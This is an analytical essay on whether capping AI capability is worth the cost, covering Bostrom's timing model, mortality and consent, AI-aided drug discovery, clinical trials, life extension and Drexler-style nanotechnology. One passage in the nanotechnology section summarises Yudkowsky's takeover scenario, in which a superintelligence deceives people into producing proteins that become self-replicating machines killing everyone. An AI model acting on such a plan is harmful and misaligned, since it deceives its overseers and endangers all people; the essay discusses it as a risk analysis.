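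Even a much weaker therapy would matter. The following example is the author's own, though it uses Bostrom's undiscounted model. Setting the slope of E(t) to zero gives a simple rule: it pays to wait as long as the risk from AI falls each year by more than

m₀(1 − P) − m₁

where P is the current risk. Suppose P is 20%. Over a year of waiting, the average person has a 2.5% chance of dying, and anyone who dies loses an 80% chance of a very long life. The year therefore costs 2.5% × 80%, or 2 percentage points of the chance of reaching that life. People also get to live through the year itself, which is worth one part in 1,400, or 0.07 points. So waiting pays if safety work lowers the risk by more than about 1.9 points that year, for instance from 20% to 18%.

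If limited AI has halved mortality, a year of waiting loses only about 0.9 points (1.25% × 80% − 0.07%), so lowering the risk from 20% to 19% is enough to justify it. If safety work reduces the risk by 10% a year, halving mortality lengthens the best wait from 8 months to about six and a half years. But if the choice is between now and never, halving mortality lowers the break-even risk only from 97% to 94%.

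Fewer people would probably die during a delay than this suggests, even without better medicine. In Bostrom's model, 2.5% of people die each year, because it spreads the deaths of everyone now alive evenly over time. The current rate is about 0.8% (170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year, among eight billion people), because most people are still far from old age. At that rate, if the risk is 20%, waiting a year is worthwhile if the risk falls by more than about 0.55 percentage points. If the death rate stayed there and safety work reduced the risk by 10% a year, the best wait would be about 11 years instead of 8 months. The death rate would rise as today's population aged, so the best wait is somewhat shorter, but still much closer to a decade than to a year.

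This correction affects the timing model more than the basic argument. People still die during a delay, and at some point further safety work saves fewer people than die because of the delay. But the correction makes a limit lasting several years look much more reasonable than it does in Bostrom's undiscounted table, even on his own view of what matters.

How much longer people should wait therefore depends partly on what limited AI can do for medicine. If it can greatly reduce deaths, few people will die because of a limit, and the limit can stay in place until the safeguards are good. Otherwise, nearly as many people will die in each year under the limit as in a year with no AI at all. One commenter complained that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* carefully estimates many things but not the likelihood of such a medical breakthrough without superintelligence. The complaint is fair,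 because Bostrom himself says the answer could move the best launch date by decades.

In reply to another comment, Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to lengthen the optimal delay, and he saw some hope that AI short of superintelligence could speed up that progress. He saw this as another reason for any pause to come as late as possible, so that people would have the strongest safe AI to work with during the pause. Someone who wants a limit just below the dangerous level could agree with all of this.

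### Jones's model of growth and extinction

The economist Charles Jones also finds that longer lives justify much larger risks, though he starts from economic growth. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) supposes that AI raises consumption by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction for each year people use it. How long they should use it depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value to them. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare, they should use it for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer and carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses its value somewhat faster, they should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. Longer lives change the answer because they are, as Jones puts it, "in the same units" as extinction. A person with two cars gains little from a third, but ten more years of life are still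 worth a great deal. Jones told SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, that halving mortality raises the acceptable risk from 4% to 25% or more. As in Bostrom's model, though, this credits the dangerous AI with the whole fall in mortality. If AI below a limit could halve mortality, only the further gains from stronger AI could justify its extra risk.

### People who are not yet alive

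Extinction would also prevent everyone who might live later from existing. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström finds it striking that Bostrom leaves these people out, because Bostrom's earlier work on the enormous number of possible future people helped lay the foundation for longtermism, the view that their welfare should count heavily in decisions now. In 2003, Bostrom argued that even very long delays to technology could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

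Under the waiting rule, someone who cares only about whether humanity survives weighs the safety gained by waiting against the chance that something else destroys humanity in the meantime. Suppose that chance is 0.1% a year and the risk from AI is 20%. Waiting a year is then worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by more than 0.1% × 80%, or 0.08 percentage points. Such a person would accept a very long limit for a small gain in safety.

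Most people care about future generations as well as their own lives, and even a modest concern for the future changes Bostrom's results a great deal. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* rebuilt the undiscounted model and assumed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, they would wait 11 years to launch superintelligence instead of 8 months. Their life expectancy would drop from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch would drop from about 19% to about 6%. The assumption delayed the launch by at least four years in every case in Bostrom's table.

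Bostrom replied to critics that he thinks the person-affecting view may deserve some weight alongside others, but isn't the whole truth. He thinks we can learn something by working out each view's consequences separately. He added that governments act more as if they cared about their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live, and that they may even harm future generations on balance by leaving them large debts.

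His description of governments is probably accurate, but it doesn't justify leaving future people out. One critic pointed out that on a strict person-affecting view, it would be no loss if everyone became infertile, as long as those alive had happy lives, and hardly any politician would agree with that. People can care much less about their great-grandchildren than about themselves and still think it would be terrible if there were none. A 10% sacrifice is a fairly modest way to express that concern.

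### Whether people would take the gamble, and who should decide

Many people would refuse a large risk of death now even if taking it would raise their life expectancy. Häggström thinks most ordinary people would reject even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000. He cites no survey, and an 80-year-old with cancer might choose differently, but he is surely right that few would accept a 95% chance.

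Bostrom concedes that few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. He accounts for this by setting risk aversion at 0.26, a typical value in health economics research. Ignoring discounting, a person with that level of risk aversion and 40 years left would refuse the toss for a prize of 80 years but accept it for 103. Plenty of people would refuse even the 103-year prize, so the models probably still understate how cautious people are.

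Bostrom also denies that the 97% figure is a recommendation. He told a critic that it only indicates when a launch would raise life expectancy, under assumptions that leave out much of what matters. The critic had noted that, in the model, a 97% chance of killing everyone is equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people, as long as the survivors get their 1,400 years. Bostrom answered that there may be reasons to treat killing a random part of the population differently from letting technology advance, and that some people object to such unequal outcomes. Both are good answers, but they are also reasons not to settle the question by life expectancy.

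Häggström calls the paper's restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown the conclusion while others use it to argue for faster AI development. That is too harsh, since Bostrom states the restriction in his subtitle and says the analysis doesn't by itself support any policy. But his line about surgery is unqualified, and it is much easier to remember than the qualifications elsewhere in the paper.

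A risk that is acceptable for one launch can also become unacceptable if companies keep launching. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who would tolerate a 2% chance that AI development causes extinction. If companies took that risk with each new model, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. Bostrom's models have a single launch, so a rule based on them would have to divide the permitted risk among all the systems companies build.

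Even a favourable gamble raises the question of who may take it on everyone's behalf. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. He notes that the driver at least asks the passengers, while AI companies have asked almost nobody. He accepts that giving each person a veto would stop nearly every large project, so he asks for democratic consent instead. In the later essay, he asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. He complains that Bostrom doesn't mention consent.

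A commenter similarly objected that the surgery comparison seemed to leave the decision to a social planner instead of the patient. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that analysing the odds is helpful regardless of who has the right to choose. He also expects the actual decision-making processes to be neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate, so he wants to know which way people should try to push them.

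This is a good defence of doing the calculation, but the comparison with surgery still fails, because a surgeon who operated on an unwilling patient would be doing wrong even if the odds were excellent. A launch would also affect eight billion people with different interests, and a single decision would bind them all. Under the waiting rule, if the risk is 20%, someone with 10 years left should wait only if the risk is falling by more than 7.9 percentage points a year, while for someone with 60 years left the threshold is only 1.3 points. Bostrom argues that policy should give extra weight to people who are badly off. This would favour an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have the least to lose and the least time to wait.

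However, the benefits might not reach those people. If only one person in ten received the new treatments, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years, and the break-even risk would still be 77%. Nine people in ten would then be risking their lives to extend someone else's. Limiting AI capability would leave time for a vote in which they could refuse, but some of the people with the most to gain from an early launch would die before it was held.

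## How much capability medicine and life extension need

The number of deaths from a capability limit depends on how well medicine can do without stronger AI. Amodei, who worked in biology and neuroscience before AI, made the best-known forecast of what stronger AI would add. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he guessed that it would compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years.

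### The AI in Amodei's forecast

Amodei uses "powerful AI" to mean a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology. It can do anything a person can do through a computer, work alone on a task for weeks, and direct laboratory robots or human assistants. Its owner can run millions of copies, each thinking 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

Amodei doesn't expect even this to transform medicine immediately. Economists define the marginal return to labour or capital as how much one more unit adds when everything else stays the same. An air force that is short of planes, for example, gains little from more pilots. Amodei applies the same idea to intelligence, asking how much being smarter helps with a given task and how soon.

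He lists five things that limit how much AI can help. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, and experiments often have to wait for earlier results. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, which has many theories but too few results to choose between them. Some systems are so chaotic that no intelligence could predict them much further ahead than people can. Laws and habits slow progress, and physics makes some things impossible. Over time, intelligence can get around some of these limits, for example by finding a cell test that replaces an animal test.

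Amodei expects AI to speed up biology tenfold, even though most of these limits affect the field badly, because about one big discovery a year arguably drives more than half of its progress. These discoveries are usually new tools, such as the gene editor CRISPR. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that talent matters more than luck. Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so many copies of an AI could pursue them at once. He stops at tenfold because someone still has to build the equipment and repeat the experiments, and he is very sceptical that anyone could fit a century of progress into one year.

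CRISPR supports this less well than Amodei thinks. He writes that biologists had known about it since the 1980s and took another 25 years to realise that they could edit genes with it. But in 1987 they had found only an odd repeated stretch of bacterial DNA. They recognised its role in immunity around 2005, once they had sequenced enough viruses to notice that bacteria carried pieces of them. Others then had to work out in the laboratory how the system cuts DNA. A genius could have saved a few years near the end, but probably not most of the 25.

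*The Engineer as Magus*, a critique of Amodei's essay, compares him to Renaissance magi and argues that his engineering "ends in a kind of magic". This is unfair, because Amodei discusses at length what intelligence can't do. But he never estimates how much each limit would slow progress, and he admits that the tenfold figure is a guess.

### Whether medicine needs AI that dangerous

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei repeats his definition of powerful AI and says that this is also the level of capability that raises civilisational concerns for him. So the AI he thinks could deliver a century of biology in a decade is the same AI he worries about. It also has all three of Aguirre's properties. Amodei insists on this because he thinks AI will transform biology only if it does nearly everything biologists do, instead of just analysing their data. A limit strict enough to rule out powerful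 AI would therefore also prevent the progress he forecasts.

His argument, however, requires less capability than his definition does. He says the big discoveries would come ten times as fast if there were many more talented, creative researchers. That is mostly a claim about the number of researchers, so millions of human-level copies might be enough. A limit on depth alone would permit those copies, but a cap on autonomy or on the number of copies might rule them out.

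Patients would also gain a lot from a smaller speed-up. If AI below a limit tripled the pace of biology, 50 years of progress would take about 17 years, compared with 5 years at Amodei's pace. The extra 12 years would be a long wait for someone who is ill now, but people who refuse the stronger AI would still get the cures 33 years earlier than without AI.

In 2024, Amodei counted his timeline from the arrival of powerful AI, which he thought could come as early as 2026. In September 2026, he forecast cures for most major diseases in 5 to 10 years, which suggests he thinks powerful AI has arrived or is about to. Current models meet part of his definition, since they can prove theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove. But nobody has shown that they are better biologists than the best humans, or that they can reliably work alone for weeks.

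The length of clinical trials makes the early end of the forecast doubtful. OpenAI says in a policy paper that they take nearly 7.5 years on average. At that pace, a drug that finishes its trials by September 2031 must have entered them by early 2024. One that finishes by September 2036 must enter them by about March 2029, which leaves AI a little over two years to find the cures. Unless trials become much faster, most of the cures will come later than Amodei hopes.

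### Drugs that AI has helped to design

Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, is a real counterpart to the imaginary pill for lung scarring. It is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and often kills within a few years. AI chose the protein to block, an enzyme called TNIK, and then designed a molecule to block it. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* describes two specialised systems, one for each job, neither of which was a general agent.

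*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that the company took about 18 months to go from choosing the protein to having a candidate drug. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* gives the usual time as 3 to 5 years, while *AI Meets IPF*, by researchers who ran the later trial, gives 2.5 to 4 years. The AI therefore saved between 1 and 3.5 years. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that the first tests in people were complete 30 months after the search for a protein began.

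*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 71 patients took the drug on one of three dosing schedules, or a placebo, for 12 weeks. Forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath, rose by an average of 98 ml in the 18 patients on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20 ml in the 17 on placebo. A change of about 80 ml is enough to matter to patients.

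This is encouraging but far from proof. The 95% confidence interval, a range that allows for chance, runs from 11 to 186 ml for the highest dose and from −116 to 76 ml for placebo. Combining the two results gives a difference of 119 ml, with an interval from about −11 to 248 ml, so the drug's true advantage could be zero. The highest dose may also look better than it is because it had the best result of the several tested. Some patients stopped treatment because of liver problems or diarrhoea.

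A larger trial should settle the matter. *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial* (McTiernan, 2026) describes a plan to treat 320 patients at 47 centres in China for a year. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that the first patient had received a dose, so the full results can't arrive before late 2027.

A trial of another new drug for the same disease illustrates why companies can't skip this step. *ALOFT-IPF* (Johnson, 2026) reports on a year-long trial of admilparant in about 1,255 adults. The lower dose significantly slowed the loss of lung function. The higher dose, twice as large, seemed to help a little, but not significantly, and chance may explain the difference. The company learned which dose would pass only by giving both to hundreds of people.

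Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is closer to approval. Nimbus Therapeutics and the software company Schrödinger designed it largely by simulating the physics of how molecules bind, with some help from machine learning. Campbell (2026), in *EADV 2026*, describes a trial in which the drug completely cleared the skin of 36.5% of patients within 16 weeks, compared with 13.9% of those taking an existing pill. American regulators should decide whether to approve it in mid-March, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). No one could lose control of software like this, and it may have produced a better drug for a common disease.

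The wider record of AI-discovered drugs is mixed. In *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, Bilodeau (2026) notes that few have reached trials. Those that have tend to do better than other drugs in phase 1, which mainly tests safety, but the advantage may not last into the later phases, which test whether a drug works. An AI-identified treatment for the nerve disease ALS failed to get beyond an early trial. There is good evidence so far that narrow AI can produce a decent molecule quickly, but much less that it can pick the right protein to target, which is the harder part.

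### Systems that redesign proteins or propose hypotheses

In August 2025, OpenAI and the company Retro Biosciences reported an experiment closer to Amodei's big discoveries. They worked on the Yamanaka factors, four proteins that can turn an adult cell back into something like a stem cell, though the process is slow and usually fails. OpenAI trained a small model on protein data and used it to redesign two of the four. In laboratory dishes, cells given the new versions produced more than 50 times as much of certain stem-cell markers as cells given the natural ones. Some researchers hope to use the factors to rejuvenate tissue, but raising marker levels in a dish is still far from making a patient younger. The model was narrow, although its developers started from a scaled-down version of a general model.

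Google's AI co-scientist, announced in February 2025, uses several copies of a general model, Gemini 2.0, to propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. When researchers asked how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria, the system took days to suggest the explanation that a team at Imperial College London had reached after years of experiments but not yet published. The system could draw on strong clues in the team's earlier papers. It also suggested existing drugs for a type of leukaemia, and some of them slowed the growth of cancer cells in the laboratory.

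Robin, which the nonprofit FutureHouse introduced in May 2025, came nearer to running a whole project. It was a team of AI agents built on general models. It read papers on dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, and proposed treating it by helping retinal cells clear debris. It then listed drugs that might do this, analysed the results when scientists tested them on cells, and suggested the next round of tests. The best candidate was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma. However, people carried out every experiment, and success in cells doesn't show that the drug would save patients' sight.

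Ripasudil supports Amodei's view that some discoveries only need someone to make the connection, since the drug and the relevant papers already existed. It also supports Aguirre's view, because the models behind Robin and the co-scientist were much weaker than those of late 2026. A cap at today's level would allow all the work described so far in this section, and would allow the same methods to be used on thousands of other diseases. But each of these systems sped up only part of a project, and none has yet cured a disease.

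### How much time faster thinking would save

Even instant discovery would eliminate only part of the time it takes to develop a drug, because the drug would still have to go through trials. In the table, finding a candidate drug usually takes 4 years and trials take 7.5. The whole process can take up to 15 years, partly because it also includes animal safety tests and regulatory review, which the table leaves out.

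| What changes | Finding a candidate | Trials | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 years | 7.5 years | 11.5 years | 1 |
| AI finds candidates as fast as it found rentosertib | 1.5 years | 7.5 years | 9 years | 1.3 |
| AI finds candidates instantly | 0 | 7.5 years | 7.5 years | 1.5 |
| Trials become a third shorter, without AI | 4 years | 5 years | 9 years | 1.3 |
| AI finds candidates as fast as rentosertib and trials take a year | 1.5 years | 1 year | 2.5 years | 4.6 |

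Unlimited intelligence would save another year and a half per drug compared with the tools that found rentosertib. Capping AI capability would therefore delay each drug by that long, for diseases that narrow tools can handle, if AI had no effect on trials. Governments could save more time than that by shortening trials by a third, which they could do without any AI.

The last row is close to what Amodei hopes for. He argues in his essay that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge numbers of patients to detect a benefit. Very good drugs go through faster, as the COVID vaccines did in nine months. In a more recent interview, he suggested that trials might take one year once AI designs better drugs.

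In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), Teslo replies that this argument confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. A company still has to recruit patients, satisfy regulators and wait for the disease to take its course, no matter how sure it is that the drug works.

Amodei is right that a strong effect makes trials smaller. The number of patients needed falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. That saves recruitment time, but it doesn't shorten the year each patient spends on treatment. The COVID vaccines were quick partly because so many people were catching the disease that researchers soon had enough cases to compare. They would have waited much longer for those cases if the disease had been rare or slow to develop.

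Teslo's best example is osteoporosis, the weakening of bones with age. Tests in rats whose ovaries have been removed predict patients' responses so well that 83.7% of phase 3 trials for the disease succeed, compared with an average of 57.8%. Yet only two new drugs are in late-stage trials. A company has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years to show that a drug prevents fractures, which costs $500 million to $1 billion. Cheap older drugs that work fairly well probably discourage investors too, but the case still shows that good predictions alone don't produce many treatments.

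Laboratory work before the trials is also slow. In *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to Amodei, McCarty points out that copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells takes up to a week, and that human cells divide only about once a day. Robots won't easily take over this work. One laboratory spent six months discovering that an experiment was failing because a chemical was leaking out of a rubber gasket. An AI directing the work through a computer might never have noticed the oily film on the dish, however well it reasoned about the enzyme.

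### How much a higher success rate would add

AI could help more by choosing drugs that work. Only about 10% of drugs that enter trials succeed, according to Teslo. If AI raised this to 50%, the same number of trials would produce five times as many drugs. Each drug would still take as long to reach patients, but a patient needs only one that works. If companies are testing five independent candidates for a disease, the chance that at least one succeeds is 41% at the present rate (1 − 0.9⁵) and 97% at the higher one (1 − 0.5⁵).

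Most of the room for improvement comes before phase 3. If 57.8% of drugs succeed in phase 3 and 10% succeed overall, only about one in six gets through the earlier phases (0.10 ÷ 0.578 = 17%). Raising phase 3 success to the osteoporosis level would increase the overall rate only from 10% to 14.5%. To reach 50%, AI would also have to raise the share that gets through the earlier phases from 17% to 60%. That means predicting which molecules will be harmful or useless in people, which animal tests have failed to do.

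A more capable AI may not be able to do this. Most AI for drug development learns from cells and animals, and Teslo argues that it would need far more data from people, which only trials can supply. A less capable model trained on thousands of small human studies might well predict better than a more capable one trained on all the research on mice. In that case, the quickest way to raise the success rate would be to run more early trials. Teslo suggests copying Australia, where an ethics committee can approve most early trials without a second review by the regulator. People in the industry told her that such trials start about twice as fast there as in the United States.

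A country that limited AI capability could make this reform at the same time. Fewer people would then die because of the limit, and the new data would help the AI that the limit still allowed. The objection that patients can't wait for safe AI is therefore partly an objection to slow trials, whose delays lead to deaths with or without a limit.

### What the mathematical results show about biology

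Within a few years, AI went from struggling with school math problems to proving the Riemann hypothesis. If biology mainly lacked good reasoning, one might expect AI to make major breakthroughs there next.

But mathematicians don't have to wait for cells to grow, and a computer can check a finished proof, so during training a model can attempt millions of problems and find out each time whether it was right. In biology, the equivalent of checking a proof may be a trial that takes years and gives an ambiguous answer. McCarty notes that biologists often can't predict even whether a plant gene will make a working protein in the bacterium *E. coli*, so they have to try it. *E. coli* is the most widely studied microbe, yet hundreds of its 4,400 or so genes have unknown functions. These facts aren't in the literature, so a better reasoner can't deduce them from it.

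AI has done well in the parts of biology that, like mathematics, have clear right answers. AlphaFold, for example, learned from more than 100,000 protein structures that scientists had already worked out. One way to make capped AI more useful is therefore to pay for more collections of this kind. McCarty wants measurements of how cells change from moment to moment, which could eventually let researchers test some ideas on a simulated cell.

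The lack of new cures since the Riemann proof is no evidence against Amodei, because the proof came only last month. A drug that entered trials that day would, at the average pace, finish them in 2034. His claim about new tools is easier to test. If reasoning is the main obstacle, biologists should soon see about ten discoveries a year on the scale of CRISPR, up from one. If AI becomes as capable as he describes and that number hardly changes after several years, the obstacle was mostly experiments and data, and strong AI was less necessary for medicine than he thought.

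### Why life extension is harder to judge

Amodei's list of likely achievements includes doubling the human lifespan to about 150. He calls this "on trend", since life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century. But most of that increase came from saving children from infections, a gain that can't be repeated. The gerontologist S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues found in 2024 that life expectancy in the longest-lived countries had been rising more slowly since 1990. They thought fewer than 15% of women and 5% of men were likely to reach 100 unless medicine could slow ageing. Amodei agrees that the new gains would need a different kind of treatment, so the old trend is weak evidence about whether AI will find it.

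In adults, the risk of dying doubles about every eight years. A treatment that halved this risk at every age would lower it to that of someone about eight years younger, and would add a little less than eight years to people's lives. Raising life expectancy from 75 to 150 would take nine or ten successive halvings. Bostrom's estimate of 1,400 years is based on an even larger change, in which the risk of dying doesn't rise with age at all.

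Trials of such treatments need not always take decades. They would for a pill that people start taking at 40 to live longer at 80. A treatment that works quickly in older people would need much less time. For a trial with two equal groups, the usual formula for the number of deaths needed is

deaths ≈ 31 ÷ (ln h)²

where h is the death rate with the treatment divided by the rate without it. This gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If a drug cut deaths by 20%, researchers would need about 630 deaths. About 2% of 70-year-olds die each year in rich countries, so a trial of 10,000 of them would take about three and a half years. If the drug halved deaths, 65 would be enough, and a trial of 1,000 people would take a little over four years.

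Such trials would be about as large and slow as those for osteoporosis, which are feasible but discourage investors. The gerontologist Nir Barzilai and colleagues have designed a trial that needs money and patience but no AI. It would give metformin, a cheap diabetes drug, to about 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 for six years. It would count new cases of heart disease, cancer and dementia as well as deaths, to get results sooner.

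Amodei thinks reliable biomarkers of ageing may be the most important thing missing. A drug can improve a biomarker without slowing the ageing it is meant to measure. This problem has already come up with rentosertib. O'Sullivan (2026), in *AI-designed lung disease drug lowers biological age markers in early trial*, reports that researchers applied six "ageing clocks", which estimate a person's age from proteins in the blood, to the patients in the 12-week trial. The results suggested that the drug might make patients biologically younger.

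The patients may instead have had slightly healthier lungs. Scarring and inflammation change the proteins in the blood, so a drug that treats the disease could lower a patient's age as measured by the clock without slowing ageing anywhere else. Griffin (2026), in *The Arising*, a physician's newsletter, says that breathing and safety remain the decisive tests. Finding out whether a younger clock reading reflects more than healthier lungs would require giving the drug to healthy older people and checking whether those whose readings improved lived longer.

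They would probably have to repeat this with several different drugs. It took 12 years for bone density to be accepted as a substitute for fractures in osteoporosis trials, and Teslo blames scattered data, poor funding and a slow regulatory process more than the difficulty of the science. AI could help by finding better markers in old trial data, if companies would share it, and a narrow tool seems to be enough for that.

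Metformin, or a drug for one disease of old age, might add a few years of life, and researchers can test such treatments now. Nobody knows what would add 75 years. It might take a long series of discoveries about how cells and tissues age, each of which AI below the limit could help people make. Or it might take an understanding of the whole body that no team of people with good tools could reach. In that case, the useful level for radical life extension could be as high as Amodei's powerful AI, or higher, and a limit would hold back treatments for most single diseases only a little but hold back treatments that let people live to 150 far more.

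## How much capability nanotechnology needs

Nobody has to test a molecular machine on patients, so its designers might be able to replace more experiments with reasoning than drug companies can. Some people think a sufficiently capable AI could design working nanomachines almost entirely by calculation. If they are right, a limit on AI capability would greatly hold back nanotechnology, and an AI above the limit might build dangerous machines before anyone noticed. Others think even a superintelligence would need years of laboratory work.

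### Drexler's factories

Drexler introduced the idea to the public in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked out the physics in *Nanosystems* (1992). Chemists usually mix molecules and let them collide at random. Drexler proposed using tiny machines to hold reactive molecules and press them together, so that each new bond forms where the designer wants it. Conveyor belts would carry molecules to rows of arms, each much smaller than a cell, and larger arms would join the resulting parts into bigger ones.

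Drexler calculated that such a factory could build a one-kilogram object in under three hours, with each arm performing about a million operations a second. At one atom per operation, a single arm would need 19 billion years to build 12 grams of diamond. But if the arms can build more arms, 50 doublings would produce about a quadrillion, which together could finish in nine minutes. The proposal therefore depends on machines that can make more like themselves.

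One route to the factory starts with diamond or something similarly stiff. The Nanofactory Collaboration, which the theorists Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle led from the early 2000s, planned to place carbon atoms one or two at a time with the tip of a microscope, and hoped eventually to build a desktop factory that ran on electricity and simple fuels such as natural gas. The other route, which Drexler suggested in 1981, starts with proteins. Engineers would design proteins that fold into simple machines, use these to build tougher machines, and use those to build the next generation.

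Living cells already contain machines of this general kind. A ribosome joins amino acids in the order specified by a strand of RNA, and its products include the proteins in new ribosomes. Programmable molecular machines that help to copy themselves are therefore possible. Yudkowsky goes beyond what cells prove. He expects that engineers could make machines as superior to bacteria as aeroplanes are to birds, because strong chemical bonds would hold the machines together instead of the weak forces that keep a protein folded.

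*grey goo is unlikely*, an essay on the physics of tiny self-copying machines, describes several obstacles to making them. Such a small machine can't keep one part hot enough to melt material while the rest stays cool. If it contains a lot of some rare element, it can't find enough in the wild to multiply, just as a shortage of iron often stops algae from growing. These are good objections to machines that spread outdoors, but they are much weaker for a factory whose owner supplies pure materials, power and cooling. Useful nanotechnology may therefore be much easier to build than the kind people fear.

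### Smalley's fat and sticky fingers

The best-known critic of Drexler's machines was Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry for discovering the carbon molecules called buckyballs. In a 2001 article in *Scientific American*, he argued that an arm would need enough fingers to control all the atoms around a reaction as well as the one it was placing, but the fingers would also be made of atoms, so they wouldn't all fit. He also argued that the fingers would be sticky, since an atom that bonded to one might not come off.

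Drexler and Smalley exchanged open letters in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes guide reactions without them. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water and make the kinds of materials found in living things, which don't include steel or silicon crystals. Drexler said his factories would work without water and would bring molecules together mechanically. Smalley still thought that pushing two molecules together would rarely produce the desired reaction.

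Drexler's supporters complain that Smalley invented an unworkable machine and then argued against it. That is a fair reply to his "fat fingers" objection, because a solid surface already holds the neighbouring atoms in place, so a tool with one narrow point may be enough to add an atom to it. But his "sticky fingers" objection was a good one. To leave an atom behind, a tool has to hold it more weakly than the surface does, and whether it does depends on the atoms involved.

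In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), a computational physicist who writes as titotal found the same problem in the Nanofactory Collaboration's own work. In one of its papers, Freitas, Merkle and their colleagues simulated a tool that pressed a pair of carbon atoms onto diamond. In four runs out of five, the tool pulled the carbon off again when it withdrew. A later paper reported that the tool succeeded every time in a better simulation, which titotal found hard to believe.

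An experiment could have settled this, but only one experimental group joined the project, led by Philip Moriarty, a physicist who had criticized the idea. The group spent ten months on diamond and got only a few blurred images, which weren't enough to tell whether a reaction had worked. It then switched to silicon, which is much easier to clean and image. The collaboration had hoped to be assembling complex structures, many at a time, by 2023, but it seems to have ended in the early 2010s without placing a single carbon atom on diamond.

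### Carbon on silicon in 2026

Researchers at CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, have since made the idea work on silicon. In an ordinary scanning microscope, nobody can be sure how the last few atoms of the tip are arranged, and they may shift whenever the tip touches something. The CBN researchers instead stand tool molecules of a known design upright on one silicon surface, then lower a flat silicon chip towards them and build on the chip. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025) describes how they used a tool to pull one hydrogen atom off the chip by mechanical means alone.

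In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) went on to place carbon. They removed two hydrogen atoms from the chip to leave a pair of reactive spots, and lined these up with a tool that carried two carbon atoms. They brought the chip closer in steps of a twentieth of a nanometre, drawing it back each time, until the carbon bonded to the chip and came away from the tool. This put the carbon where they wanted it in 184 of 197 attempts. They drew an X with nine pairs of carbon atoms, and made chains of four atoms by adding second pairs to earlier ones.

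Tools are sticky, but chemists can change how firmly they hold on. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) reports that on bare silicon, a tool of the same design left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts and often pulled a silicon atom out of the chip instead. The researchers then designed a tool to remove silicon, mainly by replacing one germanium atom with carbon so that the tool would hold on more firmly. It removed silicon in all 163 attempts.

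These results make part of titotal's verdict out of date, namely that placing even one pair of carbon atoms had proved too hard. They are still a long way from a factory. Cowie and colleagues worked at −269°C and placed one pair at a time. If each placement succeeds 93% of the time and nobody corrects the mistakes, a structure that needs 100 placements would come out right about once in 1,400 attempts.

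*Mechanosynthesis*, an article on the experiments, points out that Freitas and Merkle co-authored all three papers. Their theory was therefore not wasted. AI seems to have contributed little. In their acknowledgements, Blue and colleagues credit it only with simulating reviewers' comments on a draft. Almost any capability limit would have allowed this work, though getting from the first plans to an X took more than twenty years.

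### Whether calculation could replace the experiments

Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to be far quicker. In *AGI Ruin*, he imagines one that designs proteins and gets people to produce and mix them without knowing what they are making. The proteins form simple machines that build tougher ones, which multiply, spread around the world and kill everyone at once. He offers this as a minimum, and thinks a real superintelligence would find something better. The designs would have to work almost the first time, because years of failed experiments would give people a chance to notice.

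The equations that govern atoms are well known, so in principle an AI could test its designs in simulation, but exact simulation takes too much computation for all but small systems. Electrons repel one another, so an exact calculation has to cover every combination of their positions. Suppose a crude grid divides space into 10 points in each direction, or 1,000 in all. Describing one electron then takes 1,000 numbers, and describing two takes a million. Methane, which has only five atoms, has ten electrons and takes 10³⁰ numbers. Chemists have more efficient ways to describe a molecule that small, but the computation needed for an exact answer still grows exponentially with the number of electrons.

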